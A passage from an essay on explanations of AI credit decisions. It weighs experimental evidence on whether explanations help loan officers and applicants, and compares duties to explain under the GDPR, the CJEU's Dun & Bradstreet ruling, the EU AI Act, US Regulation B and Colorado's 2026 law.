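These findings strengthen Lazar's argument for public checking. Both research teams found the discrepancies by changing one feature and comparing many results, which a regulator could do but a single applicant could not. The findings give mixed support to Taylor's proposal to judge systems by their outcomes, because comparing refusal rates would have exposed the first model but missed most of the problem with Mistral-7B.

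### Whether operators decide better

Even an accurate explanation is of little use to a loan officer who can't tell from it when to overrule the model. Buijsman cites an experiment about fake hotel reviews.

Schemmer, Kuehl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 199 people to judge whether each of 16 reviews was genuine. Participants judged each review alone, then again after seeing a program's verdict. About half also saw a LIME explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the verdict.

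| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Accepted correct advice after a wrong answer | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a correct answer despite wrong advice | 71.9% | 69.5% |

Buijsman treats the fall from 55.5 to 53.9 per cent as a failure to benefit from a program that was 86 per cent accurate. But Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that the program was wrong about half of them. Anyone who always followed it would have scored 50 per cent, so the participants were right to be sceptical.

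In the experiment, people who saw explanations accepted more good advice than people who did not, and they were not significantly worse at resisting bad advice. However, the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly, and people were not significantly more accurate with advice than they had been alone.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* found that recruiters could trust software too much. In the study, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 CVs, either alone or with software whose quality they knew. Recruiters whose software was right 85 per cent of the time put in less effort and made worse choices than those whose software was right 75 per cent of the time.

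Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model in which a recruiter checks a candidate only if checking is worth the effort. Suppose that checking always reveals the right answer but takes effort equal to a tenth of the value of a right answer. The recruiter then checks when the software leaves a 20 per cent chance of error, but accepts the recommendation when the chance is 5 per cent, and so is wrong one time in twenty. More accurate software leaves more candidates unchecked, so recruiters can make more mistakes.

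This experiment did not vary the explanations, but under the model they could help by making checking easier. If an explanation reduced the effort of checking from a tenth to a fiftieth, the recruiter would also check candidates with a 5 per cent chance of error. Buijsman makes much the same argument and cites a few studies in which explanations designed to make checking easier reduced over-reliance and improved performance. In a 2024 experiment by Spatola, people solved puzzles with help from a chatbot. Those who got only its answers relied on it just as much after its accuracy had dropped, and explanations seemed to reduce this danger.

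Most comparisons of people's decisions with and without explanations are less encouraging. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by language models did not improve people's accuracy. People relied more on the model's predictions, but their reliance on wrong ones rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Persuasive explanations also made people slower. The paper cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, in which explanations based on features or rules often did no better than predictions alone.

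The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment with a similar result. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but they relied less on incorrect answers that came with sources or visible inconsistencies. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports research on screening innovation proposals, which found that narrative explanations can stop people from overriding flawed recommendations.

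Some studies do find an improvement, but it can be misleading. Researchers often measure "appropriate reliance", which *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes as agreeing with an AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but they did not measurably help people tell good advice from bad. People overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

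Simple persuasion can produce such a gain. Suppose an officer disagrees with a model about 100 applicants, and an explanation makes the officer accept the model's answer 10 percentage points more often, whether or not the model is right. If the model is right about 80 of them, the officer corrects eight mistakes and makes two new ones. If it is right about only 40, the officer corrects four and makes six new ones. The explanation improves decisions in the first case and worsens them in the second, although the officer understands the applicants no better in either.

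These results weaken Brand and Nannini's premise that an explanation lets an operator adopt or reject the reasons behind an output. People often adopt the reasons, but they don't seem to get much better at knowing when to reject them. The results also count against Baum and colleagues' hope that an explanation would help the manager Herbert resolve cases where he disagrees with the output of his company's software.

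Buijsman replies that the usual methods don't give people real understanding, because people who see such explanations are often no better at predicting what the system will do next. If he is right, the experiments show little about what a good explanation could achieve. That is a fair defence of the principle, but a bank that owes its officers explanations today has to use existing methods.

Officers could at least be given explanations they can check. An officer can check a debt figure of 12,000 against a bank statement in a minute, but can't easily tell whether a postcode should add 0.03 to someone's risk.

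The bank might also improve decisions without explaining anything. In a randomised experiment with loan specialists, Hoong found that a less precise risk signal led to better decisions than either the exact score or no AI. For example, a bank might tell the officer only whether the applicant's risk is above a threshold. The finding supports those who care mainly about accuracy, but it doesn't help Brand and Nannini's officer, who would have even less information than a score of 0.31 provides.

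### Whether operators want explanations

Operators may also choose not to see an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers and decide on real 10,000-dollar loans from a private American lender. An AI had predicted how likely the borrowers were to default. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80 per cent of participants chose to see these predictions, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation when they had the option.

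Some participants earned a bonus if the loans were repaid. They were more eager than the others to see the predictions but more likely to avoid the explanations, especially if they had heard that the explanations might involve race and gender. In a version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness audits, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanations.

This difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an irrelevant detail. In the study's plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), that detail was whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even. So the participants with bonuses seem to have avoided learning that a profitable decision might be discriminatory, rather than simply disliking reading.

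Participants who saw an explanation revealing that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or non-white were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable. This is good evidence for Brand and Nannini's view that explanations can give operators reasons of their own to act on. But a bank can't fulfil a duty to its officers just by putting a "Why?" button next to the score, because officers who are paid according to repayments have a reason not to press it.

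By Baum and colleagues' standard, the participants in Chan's study who had bonuses were to blame for their own ignorance. A bank that designed such a bonus would share that blame.

In a second experiment, unrelated to fairness, participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, perhaps because the borrower had not worked for two years. They said how much they would pay to find out whether this gap was the reason for the label, and then learned that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

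This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants would know not to trust the label if the gap had caused it. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 per cent and rose only when someone guided them through the reasoning.

A loan officer who has read an employer's letter is in much the same position. Grant and colleagues want the officer to consider such evidence, and Baum and colleagues want the officer to know whether the model has already taken it into account. Chan's result supports them, because an explanation is especially useful to someone who knows something the model may have missed. But the result also suggests that officers may not realise this and may not ask for an explanation. Chan's participants were members of the public, however, and training or experience might make real loan officers better at recognising when an explanation would help.

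### What applicants get from an explanation

Applicants usually want an explanation to help them find a mistake or decide what to change, while officers use one to judge whether to trust a prediction about someone else. An explanation that doesn't help the officer could therefore still help the applicant.

Buijsman notes that people contest decisions because of wrong data, missing information or bad reasoning. Access to the bank's data is enough to correct a mistyped debt, as Karlan and Kugelberg's argument implies. But an applicant who objects to the use of postcodes needs to know that the model used them, and how. Vredenburgh's argument from accountability is strongest in these cases.

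Buijsman discusses a proposal by Henin and Le Métayer to let applicants suggest a different rule and have someone test it against the one the system uses. That could help a seasonal worker who thinks the bank should consider yearly instead of monthly income. But Buijsman argues that nobody knows the exact cutoffs an opaque model uses, so it is hard to say how the new rule would differ or why it would be better.

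Applicants may not like the explanations that researchers prefer. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) looked at loan applications and targeted advertising, and found that counterfactual explanations were popular among academics but not among users. This is a reason for Vaassen, whose view favours this kind of explanation, to check whether applicants want to use it, although people can dislike explanations that are useful to them.

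If people have to request an explanation, the right to one helps only those who do. More than half of Chan's participants declined an explanation, even though they only had to choose to see it. People who have been refused a loan have much more at stake, so they may be more curious, but they also have to know that they can ask, then write to the bank and wait for a reply. The American requirement to give reasons for every refused loan avoids this problem, but the reasons can still be false.

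Giving false or incomplete reasons can do more harm than giving none. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that post-hoc explanations can make people seem to control a decision when they don't, and so shift blame from developers to the people affected. After the second refusal, Sam might think that paying off 4,000 was not enough effort, when in fact the explanation had left out the missed payments. Sam would then seem responsible for the failure, although Sam's ignorance is an excuse by Vaassen's standard.

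In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: to improve the decision, support due process, respect the people involved as agents, and strengthen the decision-maker's authority. They argue that AI-generated explanations serve only the fourth well. Having to write an opinion may make a judge think more carefully about the case, but generating a letter after a model has refused someone has no such effect on the model's decision.

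That argument is convincing on whether explanations improve the decision, at least when no human is involved. It also weakens one of Babic and colleagues' reasons for demanding justifications, that they make decision-makers stop and think. If an officer had to write down reasons before approving the refusal, there would again be pressure to think it through.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are less convincing about due process, since even an automatic letter can reveal a wrong debt figure. Their warning about authority is more serious, because language models can write persuasive reasons for bad decisions. If explanations lead operators to rely more on wrong predictions, they might also lead applicants to drop valid complaints.

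Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) propose treating explanations of credit scores as a public good, with a role for an intermediary. This would suit both Vredenburgh, who wants applicants to have free expert help, and Lazar, who wants the public to be able to check on the powerful. An intermediary with access to a lender's model could run paired tests like those of Agarwal and colleagues to check whether the model's explanations referred to credit histories it had never been given.

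## Who must explain what to whom

Someone has to give an intermediary the access it needs to test a lender's model, and someone has to write an explanation before an applicant can use it. The philosophical positions assign these jobs to different people, as the loan case helps to show.

Suppose the bank uses the linear model and a clerk enters an applicant's debts as 12,000 instead of 1,200. The debts then add 0.24 to the score instead of 0.024, which raises the total from 0.094 to 0.31, so the bank turns away someone it would have wanted as a customer.

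### Five ways to handle one refusal

The philosophers do not all discuss timing or remedies, so some entries in this table extend their arguments.

| Position | Who explains | To whom | What | When | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | The bank, with help from a free adviser | The applicant | The cut-off, the reasons for it, what makes people repay, and why the rule led to this refusal | General rules in advance, the personal part after the refusal | A chance to contest the refusal, and a new decision if the bank made a mistake |
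| Reciprocity (Brand and Nannini) | The bank or the developer | The officer | What supports the score | Before each approval, unprompted | The officer decides again, for reasons the officer accepts |
| Consideration (Grant and colleagues) | Whoever knows what the model takes into account | The officer | Which facts the score reflects and which it misses | Before each decision, unprompted | A proper decision based on the applicant's evidence |
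| Publicity (Lazar) | The bank's managers | The public or its representatives | Who authorised the system, what rules and data it uses, and whether it treats like cases alike | When the public calls for it | Limits on the bank's power, or its removal |
| Roles (Cheon, Hayes) | The developer for the model, the bank for its use | The officer, the applicant and the public | Whatever each of them can make understandable | Unprompted, unless a weightier duty overrides this one | Amends, such as a new review |

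Whether anyone finds the mistyped figure depends on who gets the explanation. Under Vredenburgh's right, the bank might write, "We refuse applicants whose risk of default is above 25 per cent. We put yours at 31 per cent, mainly because debts of 12,000 are high for your income." The applicant would spot the error. If the letter left out the debt figure, as Vredenburgh's limits on detail might allow, a good adviser would probably ask for it.

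On Brand and Nannini's account, the officer learns that debt added 0.24 to the score. That fits the 12,000 on the officer's screen, so the officer could accept it as a good reason and approve the refusal. Grant and colleagues expect the officer to consider the applicant's own evidence, so the officer is more likely to open the original form and see 1,200. The bank would then approve the loan, and the applicant might never learn about the error.

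Inspectors acting for Lazar's public would probably miss one typing error among thousands of cases. But they might find that the bank's clerks mistype one form in a hundred, or that nobody with proper authority chose the cut-off. No applicant could discover either problem from a single letter. On the role-based views, the developer could document its model perfectly and still not help this applicant, because only the bank has the form.

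### No officer, a secret model, a silent applicant

If the bank lets the model refuse people without an officer's approval, Vredenburgh's argument is unaffected. Brand and Nannini's argument would then require someone else to receive the explanation, such as the manager who set the cut-off. Grant and colleagues could object that a model limited to debt, income and credit history cannot use an employer's letter, so someone should read any letter an applicant sends. Lazar's argument becomes stronger because fewer people now exercise the same power. On the role-based views, the rest of the bank takes over the officer's share of the explaining.

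If the developer instead treats the model's weights as a trade secret and will not show them even to the bank, the bank can still disclose its cut-off and the figures it used. It can also rerun the application with different debts. With debts of 9,100 the score is 0.252, and with debts of 8,900 it is 0.248, so the bank can tell the applicant roughly how much to pay off without seeing the formula. A more complex model would need many more runs, and the bank might still miss a sudden jump in the score.

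Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to the explanations Lazar wants, because rerunning applications does not reveal what data the developer used or why it chose one model over another. Confidential briefings for the public's representatives would help. Cheon would hold the developer itself responsible. The developer's wish to stay ahead of competitors seems a weak reason to withhold information from the bank, which could sign a confidentiality agreement.

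An applicant who knows about an explanation and ignores it has little to complain about. But an applicant who does not ask may not know that the bank used a model, or may have no reason to suspect a typing error. Vredenburgh's argument therefore supports telling people, unprompted, that they can ask. It also supports putting the main figures in the refusal letter, which takes the bank very little effort because it already has them. The officer and the public need their explanations whether or not the applicant asks for one.

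### What the GDPR requires

European data protection law requires organisations to give people some information unprompted and some on request. It places most of the obligations on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. In the loan case, that is the bank.

| | Articles 13 and 14 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The bank | The applicant |
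| When the bank must respond | When it collects data from the applicant, or usually within a month of getting them from someone else | Usually within a month of the request |
| What it must say about automated decisions | That it makes them, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and their significance and likely consequences | The same, with access to the applicant's own data |
| What it can explain by then | How it scores applicants in general | How it scored this applicant |

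Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR use the same words about automated decisions, but Articles 13 and 14 impose a duty on the controller, while Article 15 gives the person a right. All three are in the chapter called "Rights of the data subject". None of them requires a bank to explain why it refused a particular application unless the applicant asks.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt the usefulness of a right to explanation under the GDPR, partly because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The paper adds that the modernised Convention 108, a Council of Europe treaty on data protection, seems more generous.

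In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice limited how far the loan officer's approval can excuse the bank. The German credit agency SCHUFA had calculated a score for a person's probability of repaying, and a lender had then refused the loan. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could say that it had decided nothing, while the lender would usually not know how the score had been calculated.

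The case involved two organisations, whereas the bank runs its own model. Even so, an officer who approves whatever the model recommends is clearly drawing strongly on the score. If the officer reads the file and often overrules the model, the bank has a better argument that Article 22 does not apply. It would be odd if the officer's review also weakened the applicant's claim to an explanation, and nothing in Vredenburgh's argument supports that conclusion.

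### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading case on explanation is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had assessed her. The company went to court and argued that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

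In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken the GDPR. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which was not enough for her to understand her score. It had also given her information showing that her credit standing was very good, although she had lost the contract because of its actual assessment. Yet the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough.

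CK went to court again. An expert advised the Vienna court that she should receive the personal data and mathematical formula the company had used, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

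When the Vienna court asked for guidance, the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. This largely vindicates Selbst and Powles in their dispute with Wachter and colleagues. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, which is close to Vredenburgh's argument from accountability.

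Because the explanation must be concise and intelligible, neither a formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. By that standard, the bank could tell the loan applicant that debts of 8,900 would have led to approval. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the favourable one it had described to CK.

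The Court added that complexity does not relieve a company of its duty to explain. Taylor's objection that some models are too complex to explain would therefore not help a lender in court. This gives lenders a legal reason to follow Robbins and avoid systems they cannot explain.

The ruling leaves some false explanations hard to detect. The Vienna court had worried that a company could give a false explanation if the recipient had no way to check it. The CJEU replied that people can already see their personal data and check that it is correct, but it did not adopt the expert's list or require companies to make the whole explanation checkable. The loan applicant could therefore find the mistyped debt, but someone whose lender blamed their debts when the postcode had been decisive would find it much harder to discover that the explanation was false.

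### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would endanger a trade secret of the controller or a third party. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception, because a regulator or court must weigh each claim of secrecy separately. The Court applied the same procedure to information about other people, such as the scores the expert had wanted CK to receive.

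In the loan case, the bank could not refuse to explain the decision by citing the developer's secrets. If it had the weights, it would have to show them to the regulator or court, and might then have to give the applicant only a plain summary. That is a sensible compromise, since the applicant needs to know that the debts were decisive, and a rival lender would gain little from that information.

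The answer is less clear when only the developer knows the weights. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand information from controllers and from processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. A developer that sold its software and never touches the applicants' data may be neither. The bank would then have to rely on its contract with the developer, so it should ask for the information before it buys the model.

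### The AI Act and its delay

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people demand that deployers of certain high-risk systems explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, which reproduces the text, people can claim an explanation only if they consider the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so the loan officer's approval would not rule out a claim. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that credit scoring counts as high-risk, and that legislators added the article late in the drafting.

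The Act surrounds this right with duties that do not depend on a request:

- **Developer to bank.** Article 13 requires providers, the Act's term for developers, to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly.
- **Bank to applicant.** Article 26 requires deployers to tell people that they are using a high-risk system to make decisions about them, or to help make them, as *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) explains.
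- **Bank to regulator.** Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it, and to notify the authorities of the results. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), this includes deployers that assess creditworthiness, but many employers that use AI to manage staff escape the requirement.

The duty in Article 13 resembles Brand and Nannini's, because the information goes to the people who use the system. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that developers supply "Explanation Cards" under Article 13, which a bank could then use to build the explanation it gives an applicant under Article 86. The officer's explanation would then be a first step towards the applicant's.

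*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes systems that a firm builds on another company's general-purpose model. That company informs the firm, and the firm informs the deployer, which is the only one of the three that Article 86 makes answerable to the applicant. If the company leaves something out, the firm and the deployer may be unable to supply it.

In July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postpones the main rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponed rules include those for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties in Articles 13, 26 and 27. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus neither amends nor postpones it, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026.

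But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply yet. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore concludes that the right will have practical effect only from December 2027. That seems the safer reading, although an applicant could argue that the right already applies to credit scoring because the Act lists it by name.

Even then, many applicants may have to wait. Under the Omnibus, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market in December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same model, so a bank could buy one in 2028 and still be exempt, provided the developer first sold the model before the deadline and has not significantly redesigned it. Developers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the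 same, so a welfare claimant may gain a right to an explanation of a decision made with an old system before a loan applicant does.

The Omnibus does not change the GDPR. Under the European Union's text, the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from special provisions such as one on using sensitive data to correct bias. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate law that would change the GDPR, including Article 22.

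Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR provides much of that right for automated refusals. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which national laws were due to apply from November 2026, covers most ordinary loans. If a credit assessment involves automated processing, borrowers can ask for an explanation and a human review, and the lender must tell rejected applicants, without being asked, that they can request a human assessment. Article 86 may therefore matter more to job applicants than to loan applicants.

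### Reasons as part of a right

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to good administration, which includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions". It therefore combines a right with a duty. The article applies to the EU's own institutions, so it does not bind a private bank. When national authorities apply EU law, they may have a similar obligation under its general principles.

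In 1957 the Treaty of Rome required the Council and the Commission to state the reasons for their regulations, directives and decisions, but did not call this anyone's right. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, proclaimed in 2000, presented the obligation as something individuals can claim. Stated reasons help the people affected to challenge a decision and help judges to review it, whichever form the law uses, so this history doesn't show that the moral basis for giving reasons changed or that duties come before rights.

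### American refusal letters

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require lenders to notify applicants of a refusal, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender can choose either to give its specific reasons in the notice or to tell applicants that they have a right to the reasons if they ask within 60 days.

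Lenders must give the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors they considered or scored. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. But lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. One of the standard reasons on Regulation B's sample form is "excessive obligations in relation to income". An applicant who owed only 1,200 would be puzzled by that and might call the bank. A seasonal worker would not learn from it why the bank looks at monthly income.

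Under Regulation B, a lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give its notices and reasons orally. This answers part of Taylor's complaint about the burden of explanation, since a small credit union can meet the requirement by talking to the applicant.

If the lender relied on a credit agency's report to refuse the application, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to notify the applicant. The lender must name the agency, explain how to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it, and state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. American applicants therefore go to the lender for reasons and to the agency for corrections. European law can treat the same kind of agency as having made a decision itself, so CK could demand an explanation from the company that had scored her.

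### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, reported on 20 November that the new law would take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions, which cover a narrower range of businesses. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) adds that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the Colorado law.

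Colorado's new AI law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, including those about loans, jobs, housing and public benefits. 葉 (2026) summarises the law for Taiwanese readers in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and tell the person how to request more information or a meaningful human review. People can also have incorrect personal data corrected. Developers must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data.

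This arrangement has a clear advantage over the GDPR for the loan applicant, because the bank has to explain the refusal without being asked. The law can still apply when an officer approves the decision, since a score can materially influence a human's decision. The state's attorney general has been consulting on how much influence a tool must have for the law to apply.

The new law also dropped several requirements that did not depend on individuals. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), organisations no longer have to carry out impact assessments. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that developers no longer have to maintain a public inventory of uses or disclose known risks of discrimination to the attorney general. The old law would have given the public much more of the information Lazar asks for, while the new one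 concentrates on people who received a bad result.

Goodwin attributes Colorado's change to worries about over-regulation, and Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) points to federal pressure, including a presidential order in December 2025 that singled out the state's 2024 law. Neither reason is that applicants' claims matter more than the public's. Legislatures often choose the form of a law for reasons of cost, politics or convenience, so the form is poor evidence of why anyone morally deserves an explanation.

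### Using rights and enforcing duties

CK's dispute was over 10 euros a month, yet more than five years passed between the Austrian judgment in her favour and the European one, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Most people would reasonably have given up. A right that depends on a request protects people who know about it and have the time and persistence to use it, and they may not be the people lenders treat worst.

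The law can reduce the need for persistence. The GDPR lets non-profit organisations bring complaints on behalf of people who agree, which gives those people something like Vredenburgh's free adviser. Regulation B's notices inform applicants who have not received reasons that they can ask for them. Neither measure helps someone who does not realise that a plausible explanation is wrong.

Duties that apply without applicants having to ask may still achieve little if nobody enforces them. EU countries had until August 2025 to choose the authorities that will supervise the AI Act, but in summer 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported that only a few had notified the Commission of their main contact points. The Act lists fines for deployers that break Article 26 but not for those that refuse an explanation under Article 86, so each country has to set that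 penalty.

Colorado leaves enforcement entirely to the attorney general. 葉 reports that individuals cannot sue, and that until 2030 organisations have 60 days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. The attorney general's office has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Businesses dislike the uncertainty, and Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least a year to comply. The applicant has more reason to worry, because a letter so vague that it conceals the mistyped debt may be neither egregious nor intentional, and the applicant cannot sue the bank under this law.

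Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, by contrast, an applicant can sue the lender for damages, so enforcing the lender's duty depends less on a busy regulator. But the applicant must again know that something is wrong, and must be able to afford a lawsuit. A regulator could find the mistyped debt without a complaint by checking a random sample of refusal letters against the original application forms.
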